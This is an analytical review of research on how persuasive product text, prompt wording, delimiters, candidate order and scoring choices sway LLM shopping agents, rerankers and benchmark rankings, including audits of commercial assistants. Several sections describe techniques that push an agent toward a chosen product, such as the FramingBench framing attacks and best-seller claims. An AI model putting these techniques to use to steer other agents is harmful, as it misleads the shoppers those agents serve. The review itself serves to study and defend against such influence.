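Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in a more realistic setting. Each model had to browse two product pages and add one product to a basket. The researchers inserted one of ten short phrases below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a notice that a newer version was available. They used 50 pairs of products and gave the same choices to 30 people.

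The phrases shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points on average. The effect on models ranged from close to zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. It was generally larger when nothing else separated the products. For GPT-5, it rose from 13.4 points on the original pairs to 53.3 points on pairs with the same price and customer rating. A phrase may therefore have a large effect in an experiment with closely matched products and a much smaller one in a shop where ratings and prices differ. The human participants did not see the matched pairs, so only the models' smaller effects on the original pairs can be compared with the effect on people.

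In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows. They asked one model to improve a product's description without inventing features, then measured how often another model bought the product before and after the change. The purchase rate rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

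As with synonym swaps in the shopper's question, a few large changes produced most of the small average gain. The edit had no significant effect in 75% of the combinations of product category and buyer model. The other six gained between 9.0 and 23.6 points and account for about 90% of the total gain. The largest gain was for an iPhone cover with Gemini as the buyer.

Position on the page often mattered more than the description. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it, from a starting rate of 4.5%. For a product that a model would otherwise buy 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. A scarcity label lowered the rate for Gemini and had no clear effect on the other two models.

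### Sentences with no useful information

When researchers add a sentence to a product's description, the product may rise because of what the sentence says or simply because the description has an extra sentence. Researchers can separate the two effects by using a neutral sentence as a control. Filandrianos and colleagues did not include one when they tested the marketing experts' sentences, and Cherep and colleagues compared their phrases with no phrase at all. Allouah and colleagues compared each improved description with the original, so some of the gains they measured could come from the rewriting itself rather than the improvements.

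Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, provide the best evidence on neutral sentences. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and asked which the model would recommend. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence to find out how much the sentence was worth.

If *S(g)* is the share of choices that go to this product when it costs *g* per cent more than its rival, the price-equivalent of the sentence is

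*PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }*

or the smallest premium at which the product no longer wins more than half the time. The researchers tested eight premiums from 0% to 26% and estimated the crossing point from the results on either side of it. At each premium they collected 144 choices from six pairs of products. They balanced both the order of the products and which of the two carried the sentence, because models tend to favour whichever product they see first. These are the results for GPT-4o with headphones:

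| Sentence added | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "A product that people love." | 1.1% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the serial number sentence in about 100% of trials, the same rate as for the best-seller claim. But a price rise of about 2% cancelled the effect of the serial number, while cancelling the effect of the best-seller claim took a rise of about 13%. Win rates at equal prices therefore don't show how much stronger the best-seller claim was. An irrelevant sentence can decide almost every choice between otherwise equal products and still have very little effect when the products really differ.

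Two further controls support this reading. When both products had a neutral sentence, one sentence was worth only 0.9% more than the other. When the best-seller claim competed against a neutral sentence of similar length, it was worth 10.6%, so most of its effect comes from its meaning. The neutral sentence was worth 2% or less on all the other models with a reported comparison, including versions of Claude and Llama.

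In the same study, adding "Recommended by audio experts" to the text about a coffee machine produced a gain of 1.9%, and changing "audio" to "coffee" raised the gain to 21.6%. Approval from coffee experts is a much better reason to buy a coffee machine, so the large effect of a single word looks like good judgement here.

Rewording a description without changing its facts has a modest effect in the few tests available. Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one product's description, each with the same specifications and the same claims about popularity and limited stock. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The test covered only one pair of products, but it suggests that phrasing has some influence of its own. Nimase and colleagues found a smaller effect when they rewrote descriptions to be more fluent or to use simpler language, with gains of at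 most 0.02, less than a fifth of a place in a list of ten.

### When responding to a phrase is a mistake

If two pairs of headphones are otherwise the same and one has sold 10,000 units, the sales figure is weak evidence that buyers like it, and a shopper with no other information would be right to use it. Some of the negative effects are defensible too. An item with limited stock may sell out before the shopper can buy it, and a product for a select group may not suit someone who has only asked for "suggestions". Buecheler and colleagues accept that their measure does not by itself show irrational bias, because for an informative sentence it combines the effects of the information and its presentation.

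This defence is weaker when the seller wrote the sentence. A seller can call any product a best-seller, and a model that reads only the description can't check. A careful shopper would give such a claim less weight than a specification that someone could verify. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, do the same when choosing between software tools, such as weather services, from their providers' descriptions. Wang used neutral filler to even out the length of the descriptions. One phrase of general praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", increased a tool's share of choices by 31 percentage points for nano and 39 for mini. Adding a checkable specification worked about as well, so the models gave verifiable claims no extra credit.

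*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, which Kumail Alhamoud of MIT presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, tests models against the principle that a ranking should not change if the products have not changed. Shopping assistants often rely on comparison articles from other websites, whose writers can favour a product by how they present it. The paper's benchmark, FramingBench, applies 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising to such documents while preserving the products' specifications. It covers 10 consumer domains and seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Sonnet. The rankings of all seven changed, and the strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

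The 76% is the highest result among 19 techniques, and how to interpret it depends on how often the chosen product would have come first anyway. If an article compared five equally good products, each would come first 20% of the time. A change of rank may not always be an error, because shoppers care about facts other than specifications and an article's author may have opinions worth hearing. The specifications were held fixed, so the product itself did not improve, but the model may still have received new evidence about it.

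Stating the same fact in two ways gives a stricter test. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and another with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which imply the same return rate. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones with the positive version, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference. GPT-4o was also indifferent between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", so it does not respond to every change of form. One could still argue that a seller who chooses to mention returns is hinting at a problem, but a 22.3% premium is too large for a hint to explain easily.

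The clearest mistakes are in Wang's experiment, where some of the praised tools could not do the job, so choosing them was wrong even if praise can be useful evidence. In one case, the user needed 15 sources and the praised search tool returned only five. Across tasks with a numerical limit like this, four kinds of praise together raised nano's choices of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21% on fewer tasks. Neither model ever chose a tool that did not cover the right region or language, with or without praise. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so the contrast needs a new test.

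### Tests of defences

Filandrianos and colleagues tried to counter persuasive product text by instructing the model to act as an unbiased recommender and focus on product features. Popularity claims still raised recommendation rates by 13 to 38 points among the products with significant changes. Also turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning did not solve the problem.

FramingBench similarly found that standard defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model inside a document, were largely ineffective. One likely reason is that a flattering comparison contains no hidden instruction to detect. Alhamoud describes the techniques as the same ones people use to persuade one another.

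Two other approaches worked better on FramingBench. The first was to clean the documents before the model ranked the products. In Wang's experiment, removing sales text from listings that already set out each tool's limits in separate fields raised correct choices by about 13 points for both models. But cleaning can also remove persuasive text that is useful. Filandrianos and colleagues give the example of a genuine discount. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a scoring prompt meant to distinguish useful persuasive text from manipulation. It gives a low manipulation score to a plain statement that a product has a certification, and a high score to a series of endorsements that press the reader to choose the product. In the first baselines from *When words nudge decisions*, a research competition that follows on from *Bias Beware*, cleaning helped but left room for improvement.

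The other approach was to have users state their criteria. Cherep and colleagues found that telling a model that the user did not trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the inserted phrases. In early tests by Filandrianos and colleagues, however, models asked for products under $200 sorted by price and disregarded other features. Stated criteria also do not always protect the user. Kumar and Lakkaraju's prompt asked for an affordable coffee machine, but their nonsense string still put a $199 model at the top of the list.

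## Experiments that change the ranking instructions or a separator

Ranking instructions apply to every request, so a badly chosen word in them can affect every list that a search tool or shopping assistant produces. Most experiments on this wording use document search, because researchers can score the results against existing human judgements of relevance. Similar experiments exist for leaderboards that rank language models by their test scores, where a small change to the test prompt can reorder the models.

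### Three words in a reranker's prompt

Reranking prompts often begin by giving the model a role, such as an intelligent assistant that ranks passages. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, tested how much the wording of the role matters. A typical role is "You are a capable search assistant that can rank passages carefully", where only "capable", "can" and "carefully" vary. Ten adjectives, three modal verbs and ten adverbs give 300 positive roles. Another ten adjectives, such as "clumsy" and "hopeless", and ten adverbs, such as "wrongly" and "horribly", give 300 negative ones.

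They tried the roles on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using web-search queries from TREC-DL 2019, a standard collection. With negative roles, nDCG@10 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 depending on the three words. Even the highest score was below those of Ma and colleagues' two GPT-3 prompts on queries from the same collection. Positive roles gave much steadier scores, which the paper shows only in a plot.

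Negative roles are an odd way to measure sensitivity, because many of them are instructions to rank badly. A model that ranks passages badly after an instruction to rank them "incorrectly" has followed its instructions. In their design, Wang, Qi and their co-authors expect a model with a negative role to answer "No" when asked about a relevant document. "Wrongly" and "falsely" are also instructions to fail, while "slowly" and "sadly" are not, so a model that follows instructions would produce a wide range of scores. Measurements inside the model fit this reading, since the adverb, which describes how to rank, had a larger effect than the adjective or the modal verb. The range from 0.094 to 0.555 is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a developer replaces "talented" with "expert".

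The pairwise results are harder to explain as the model following its assigned role. When the model scored documents one at a time, positive roles did better than no role and negative roles did worse, as expected. But when it compared documents in pairs, some positive roles did worse than no role, and some negative roles did as well as positive ones or better, so adding "expert" to a pairwise prompt may not help.

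Researchers have worried about the wording of these prompts since at least 2024, when *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues) tested 1,248 prompts. Researchers had proposed several ranking methods, each with its own prompt, so a new method could look better just because its prompt was better worded. Sun and colleagues found that the prompt could affect the quality of a ranking more than the choice between methods such as pointwise and pairwise. They also found that giving the model a role helped, but they compared only one role with none. Wang and colleagues designed their 600 roles to fill that gap.

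### Wording compared with the order of the candidates

Pairwise and listwise rerankers also respond to the order in which the prompt lists the candidates. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *ListT5*, measured this by giving models one relevant passage among five and moving it from first place to fifth. On TREC-COVID, a collection of queries about the coronavirus, GPT-4 picked the relevant passage 95.9% of the time when it came first and 71.4% when it came last. GPT-3.5 fell from 81.6% to 61.2%. These percentages come from only 49 queries, so each query accounts for about two percentage points. On a collection of financial questions, GPT-4 fell less, from 94.6% to 84.8%.

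They also tested whole lists. A keyword search supplied 100 candidates per query, and the researchers compared the final ranking when the reranker received them in the search engine's order and in random order. The scores are averages of nDCG@10 over five collections, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reranker | Search engine's order | Random order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sliding window | 58.1 | 49.3 | 8.8 |
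| RankVicuna, sliding window | 59.1 | 57.4 | 1.7 |
| ListT5, sliding window | 60.0 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| ListT5, knockout tournament | 60.0 | 59.6 | 0.4 |

RankVicuna is an open model trained for reranking. ListT5, the researchers' own model, reads the passages separately before comparing them, which should weaken any preference for passages at certain positions in the prompt. Part of each loss from shuffling may be reasonable rather than a sign of bias, because the search engine tends to put better passages near the top and shuffling removes that information.

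These losses are hard to compare with the effect of wording. On TREC-DL 2019, shuffling lowered GPT-3.5's score by 5.9 points and RankVicuna's by 1.8, while the scores with negative roles covered a range of 46 points. But no sensible developer would give a reranker a negative role, and neither study tested both ordinary rewordings and shuffled candidates on the same model. For developers who run a listwise reranker, order is probably the more persistent problem, because they can settle the wording once, but the search step supplies a new list of candidates for every query. Candidate order doesn't affect pointwise rerankers, though wording still does.

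Order also affects choices between products. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, had six models recommend cars for 150 requests from Reddit. They then showed each model its own recommendation beside a car that people had mentioned in reply to the same request, once in each order. Llama 8B picked the first car in both orders in 25.6% of trials. It picked its own recommendation in both orders in 59.1% of trials, compared with 78.5% to 85.8% for the other five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

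A test of a new instruction word needs to present the candidates in several orders for each wording. With only one order, a word that makes the model favour whichever product is listed first could look like a word that makes it favour a particular product.

### One character between worked examples

Test prompts for language models often contain a few worked examples, each a question with its answer, before the question the model has to answer. (A zero-shot prompt contains none.) The character that separates the examples is called the delimiter. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 delimiters (a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

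The main test was MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to science. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Best score and delimiter | Worst score and delimiter | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0%, newline | 33.7%, & | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0%, ! | 41.5%, # | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2%, ! | 30.8%, ? | 29.4 |
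| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2%, ! | 64.2%, closing bracket | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6%, @ | 33.0%, ? | 45.6 |

With 14,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on each score is less than one point, so chance can't explain these spreads. (The full results contain a lower score for Qwen, 40.1% with a dollar sign, which would make its spread 25.0 points.) As with synonym swaps, though, the spread measures only the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation across the 30 delimiters was between 3.7 and 6.0 points for the three smaller models. GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points is largely due to the question mark and the colon. Without them, its scores range from 61.0% to 78.6%.

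In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, when the three smaller models all get the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that changing only the delimiter can put any model in the lead. The gaps between the models do change a great deal. With a newline, Gemma scores 54.0%, Qwen 52.5% and Llama 52.0%. With an exclamation mark, Qwen leads Gemma by 5 points and Llama by 17.

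Llama can rank first if the models get different delimiters, for example a newline for Llama and a hash sign for the other two. People make this kind of comparison whenever they use scores from differently formatted tests to compare two models.

The larger Llama was not reliably steadier than the smaller one. Its spread was slightly narrower on MMLU and narrower on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (2.6 points against 5.8), but wider on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (40.0 points against 29.1). Adding more worked examples did not reliably make results steadier either. In sorting banking queries into categories, the 8B model's accuracy could range from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples.

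### What the delimiter changes, and the effect of naming it

Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a task in which the model finds a given key in a list and returns the value next to it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. The researchers then measured attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, with a newline and with a space as the delimiter. The correct key's attention score, relative to the average for the other keys, was 25% higher with the newline.

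They calculated these scores by feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. The scores therefore measure how much the answer depends on the key, rather than reading the model's attention weights directly. The result covers one model and two delimiters, and it doesn't explain why a newline would help. One possible reason is that newlines are more familiar to the model. In a public dataset for training models to follow instructions, they made up 67% of the delimiters counted. But the count covered only five characters and left out the exclamation mark, which also did well.

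The researchers' main remedy was to add a line to the prompt specifying which character separates the examples. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. In the full results, the effect on robustness, measured by the gap between the best and worst delimiters, was much less consistent. The table gives that gap in points, before and after the researchers added the line.

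| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.3 → 17.5 | 25.0 → 15.7 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 → 46.4 | 5.1 → 2.1 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.8 → 6.4 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 2.6 → 1.7 |

The gap between delimiters narrowed in five cases and widened in four. For the smaller Llama on CommonsenseQA, results improved a lot with most delimiters but barely with the underscore, so the gap grew even though the average nearly doubled. Naming the delimiter takes little effort and, on this evidence, is usually worth doing for accuracy, but it's still necessary to test more than one.

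Su and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama further. Varying the delimiters at random during this training brought no consistent benefit over ordinary training. With ordinary training, the model's MMLU scores already varied little, from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 delimiters, so a small model can be almost unaffected by the delimiter. There are no scores from before the extra training, so it is unclear whether the training made the model steady.

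### Synonyms and grammar in test questions

A delimiter has no meaning, so changing it is a clean test of sensitivity, but it is not very similar to changing a word. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of the test questions. They had a language model rewrite three tests with synonyms, and separately had it change the grammar of sentences, for example from active to passive. They ran 23 models at temperature zero on the original and altered versions.

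The three tests were MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD has models find answers in Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA asks open questions about medical cases, with a maximum score of 50 per case. To compare the order of the models before and after the changes, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation:

*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

*C* is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both tables, and *D* is the number of pairs that swap. *τ* is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so *D* is about 253 × (1 − *τ*) / 2, ignoring ties.

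| Test | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar | *τ*, synonyms | *τ*, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, points) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap, points) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Scores fell most on MMLU, but the order of the models hardly changed. Replacing words with synonyms reversed the order of only about three of the 253 pairs of models, because most models lost a similar amount. All 18 models that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Someone choosing a model from the MMLU table would usually make the same choice with either version, but comparing one model's original score with another's score on the altered version would be badly misleading.

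The order was less stable on the other two tests, where about 9 to 16 pairs of models swapped. On SQuAD, synonyms moved GPT-4.1 nano from 8th place to 12th, and changes in grammar moved OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 14th to 9th. A one-point difference in score can move a model several places because seven models have original word-overlap scores between 88.9 and 90.7. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gap that small is weak evidence of which model is better, even before any rewording.

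Some of the drop on MMLU also comes from bad synonyms. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Another option changes from "Expectancy-value", also an established term, to "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model had instructions to preserve technical terms but did not follow them here, and a person who knew the subject might also hesitate over the altered options.

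Larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (the correlation between size and drop was 0.84), which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size does not make models more robust. The correlation may arise partly because the smallest models scored close to or below chance on the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

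### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the methods used to score answers create much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Tests of open models on multiple-choice questions often use log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option with the highest probability as the model's choice without having the model write an answer. If the model would have begun with "The correct answer is", the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the answer may be a poor guide to what it would have written. Other tests let the model write and then search the text for a fixed pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong.

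Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers. They scored the answers with the usual methods and also had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

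That is the most favourable of the three multiple-choice tests. On OpenbookQA, another science test, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.42 to 0.74. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. With four models, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a value of 0.50 still means frequent reordering. On a mathematics test, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, which suggests that the problem is rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

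The objection applies to the delimiter experiment. Su and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood, but for GPT-4o they searched the written answers for a pattern, after finding that their first pattern extracted answers incorrectly. GPT-4o's score of 33.0% with a question mark may partly reflect answers that the second pattern also missed. The 8B Llama got 62.8% on MMLU in the experiment by Kostić and colleagues, with no worked examples, but never more than 52.0% with any of the 30 delimiters, which suggests that something about the delimiter set-up lowered its score even with the best delimiter. The researchers did not rescore the answers with a judge, so it is unknown how much of the 18 to 29 points for the smaller models would remain under a better scoring method.

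Scoring is less likely to explain the whole drop in the synonym experiment. One of the experiment's measures for SQuAD gives credit for answers that mean the same as the correct one, and all 23 models still scored lower on that measure after the synonym changes.

Individual answers can change even when average scores stay steady. As a check on the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. They present this as evidence of robustness, but for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for 48% of the questions. Gains and losses can cancel in a total score, as they can in the average effect of a synonym swap, but the individual change is what matters to a company whose product is one item on a list.

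The objection is much weaker for pointwise rerankers, because they sort documents by the probability of a single token, regardless of what the model would go on to write. A shift that would be a scoring artefact in a multiple-choice test therefore changes the actual ranking.

Recommendation studies face a version of the scoring problem when software has to find product names in free text. Hallak and colleagues gave 176 requests for laptop advice to the 70-billion-parameter Llama and collected three answers per request in each of two formats. In one, the model answered freely, and in the other, it listed candidates and then chose one by number. The chosen laptop matched one that people had mentioned in reply to the same request on Reddit 28.0% of the time for free answers and 44.9% for numbered choices, a gap of 16.9 points with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 26.1.

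Most of that gap came from answers the software couldn't read. It found a product in only 75% of the free answers, while every numbered choice was valid. It could miss an explicit recommendation of a "Dell XPS 13" in free text but count the same recommendation when it was given as a numbered choice. The 54 requests with at least one unreadable answer accounted for 84 of the 89 extra matches. On the other 122 requests, the gap was 1.4 points, with an interval from −9.6 to 12.3. Hallak and colleagues treat this as a check rather than a corrected estimate, because requests that produce readable answers may differ from the rest and the interval allows a difference of around ten points in either direction.

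## Audits of public assistants under rewording and repetition

Auditors send questions to a commercial AI system as its provider runs it, usually with web search, and record the answers. They can't see the model's logits or control which web pages it reads, but the answers are closer to what a shopper would see than those from an experiment on a small open model. Companies that sell to marketers have done much of this work, and their headline results seem to contradict each other. One company found that rewording a question replaces more than half of the recommended brands, while another found that it rarely changes which brands appear.

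### Unusual's test of reworded questions

The finding that more than half of the brands change comes from a May 2026 study by Jack and colleagues at Unusual. They sent questions to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, with each company's web search switched on. They wrote about five variants of each of about 20 questions on business software, professional services and consumer products, then ran every variant 20 times on each of three set-ups, for about 6,000 runs. For the rerun baseline, they ran a separate set of 50 questions 30 times on each of four set-ups within a single day, for another 6,000 runs.

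Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, read each answer and identified the brands it recommended. A brand counted only if both models identified it. The last column of the table converts each Jaccard similarity into the share of one list that also appears in the other, assuming lists of equal length.

| Two answers compared | Jaccard similarity (95% interval) | Share of each list in common |
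|---|---|---|
| Same question, same set-up | 0.50 to 0.61 across set-ups | 67% to 76% |
| Same question, different providers | 0.33 | 50% |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 (0.215 to 0.361) | 45% |
| Added or changed constraint | 0.135 (0.098 to 0.175) | 24% |

A brand on the list had roughly a 67% to 76% chance of appearing again when the researchers repeated the question, and about a 45% chance when they reworded it. Jack and colleagues conclude that the prompt's wording affects the choice of brands more than the buyer's needs do. Their figures give some reason to doubt this, because the overlap between lists fell much further when the buyer's request changed along with the wording.

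They also write that rewording a question changes the list more than switching provider does, because the overlap is 0.288 after rewording and 0.33 between providers. But the interval for rewording extends to 0.361, so the data don't establish this. Another study from Unusual, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), reports an overlap between providers of 0.349 to 0.356 across four batches, also within that interval.

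The audit's 0.288 figure for cosmetic rewordings combines synonym swaps, such as its best-known example of changing "best CRM" to "top CRM", with complete rewrites, such as changing "what are the best CRMs?" to "recommend a CRM". There is no separate figure for synonym swaps, so the audit does not show how much a one-word change alters the list. The effect is probably smaller than that of a complete rewrite.

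### Weaknesses in the comparison

The gap between 0.288 and the baseline measures the effect of wording only if both sets of questions are equally stable when repeated. Stability varies a great deal between questions. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode up to ten times each within a day. The average Jaccard similarity between brand lists was 0.48 for consumer electronics, 0.46 for telecommunications and 0.33 for sporting goods. (Schulte is affiliated with the company Aurora Intelligence.) If Unusual's 20 base questions were as unstable as the sporting goods questions, almost none of the gap would be due to wording. That is an extreme case, but with so few questions a somewhat lower baseline is quite possible. Jack and colleagues ran each variant 20 times, so they could have calculated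 a baseline from those same runs.

Some of the cosmetic rewordings may also change the request. "Recommend a CRM" asks for one product, and "what are the best CRMs?" asks for several. If one answer names a single brand and the other names that brand and four more, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.2, even though the answers don't conflict.

The verb can also change which brand models name most often. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models for one brand in each of 42 categories. The most common answer to "Name a running shoe brand" was Nike, but when Parikh asked the models to recommend one, it was Brooks. Changing "Name" to "Choose" changed the most common answer in 6 of the 42 categories, and asking "Can you recommend" changed it in 16. When Parikh reran the "Name" question, models repeated their own usual answer 89% of the time. They gave that same answer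 73% of the time with "Choose" and 57% with "recommend". These effects are large for such small changes, but they are not clearly mistakes, because someone who wants a recommendation isn't asking for the most famous brand.

The figure for constraints, 0.135, has a similar problem. It covers changes of region or language, such as "best CRM in the UK" and "best CRM in Germany", and steps from a broad request to a narrow one, such as from "CRM" to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". These buyers should get partly different lists, but nobody has worked out how different. The figure also leaves out the audit's third kind of constraint, a changed modifier such as "AI CRM" for "CRM". Of the three kinds, this is the closest to a one-word change, so the figure doesn't show what adding one word does.

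Extracting brands from the answers adds noise. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini read the same answer, the Jaccard similarity between the brands they marked as recommended was only 0.65 to 0.67. This noise should affect reruns and rewordings alike, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them. It could still contribute if some wordings produce answers that are harder to classify. For example, an answer to "compare top CRMs" may discuss several products without clearly endorsing any. Counting every brand mentioned would avoid this judgement, but Jack and colleagues report that measure only for reruns, where the similarity was 0.45 to 0.52.

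It is also uncertain how well the results apply to the websites that shoppers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 product questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and sent each one to the matching programming interface a fraction of a second after the website had answered. On average, the website and the programming interface shared only 12.0% of their displayed web domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Schulte and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.23 between the sources in repeated ChatGPT answers, so some of that difference is ordinary variation. On ChatGPT's website, the product overlap between two runs of the same question is already so low (0.18) that a synonym could not lower it much further.

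Jack and colleagues' result is good evidence that rewording a prompt changes recommendations more than repeating it does, since a gap of 21 to 32 points is hard to explain by extraction noise or a slightly mismatched baseline. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, particularly when only one word changes.

### More reasoning did not help

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Jack and colleagues thought more effort might make recommendations steadier. With more effort, the similarity between reruns rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute very little of either change to effort. Between different wordings, more effort raised or lowered the similarity by no more than 0.05. An improvement of 0.05 would close at most about a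 quarter of the gap.

To save money, the reworded questions were not run on Claude Sonnet at high effort, so the finding about wording comes from one small model. The test was also not very precise, with an interval of about 0.07 either side of the cosmetic average. The finding does agree with that of Filandrianos and colleagues, who found that marketing phrases still influenced Claude's choices with extended reasoning turned on.

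Jack and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes answers more consistent in mathematics because there is one correct answer. A question about the best CRM has many defensible answers, and more reasoning does not single one out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing open-ended shopping questions with ones that have a single right answer.

### SparkToro's volunteers

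Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience-research company SparkToro, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking, had about 600 volunteers paste identical questions into the assistants and send back the answers, as Fishkin describes in a recorded talk, SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* (January 2026) reports a total of 2,961 runs of 12 questions on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search answers. The volunteers kept their normal settings, so personalisation may explain some of the variation.

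ChatGPT and Google each returned the same set of brands less than once in 100 runs, and the same brands in the same order less than once in 1,000. An exact match is a very strict test, and two answers can fail it while sharing most of their brands. Suppose that twelve brands each appear in 80% of answers, independently of one another. Two answers would both include or both omit a given brand 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so they would match on all twelve less than 1% of the time (0.68¹²). Yet their Jaccard similarity would average about 0.67, higher than any of Unusual's rerun baselines.

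A few names did recur in most of the volunteers' answers. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers about cancer care, but came first in only about a third of them. Across all the questions, the three most-mentioned names appeared in an average of 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. Fishkin concludes that whether a name appears is meaningful but its position is random. The claim about position is too strong, because if a typical answer named more than three hospitals, City of Hope came first more often than it would in a random order.

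To test rewording, Fishkin and O'Donnell asked people to each write a question about headphones for a relative who travels a lot. The 142 questions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.081, where 1 means the same. Even so, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of 994 answers. Fishkin says these rates looked almost the same as those from running one of the questions 100 times.

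Leading brands do well on average across many wordings in these results, but an average can hide large effects of wording. A brand that appears in 95% of answers to half the wordings and 35% of answers to the rest has an overall mention rate of 65%, which is in the middle of the range for headphones. Gumshoe ran the 142 questions through seven families of models, and 142 × 7 is 994, so each model probably answered each question once. With a single answer per wording, nobody can tell whether Bose is missing because of the wording or by chance.

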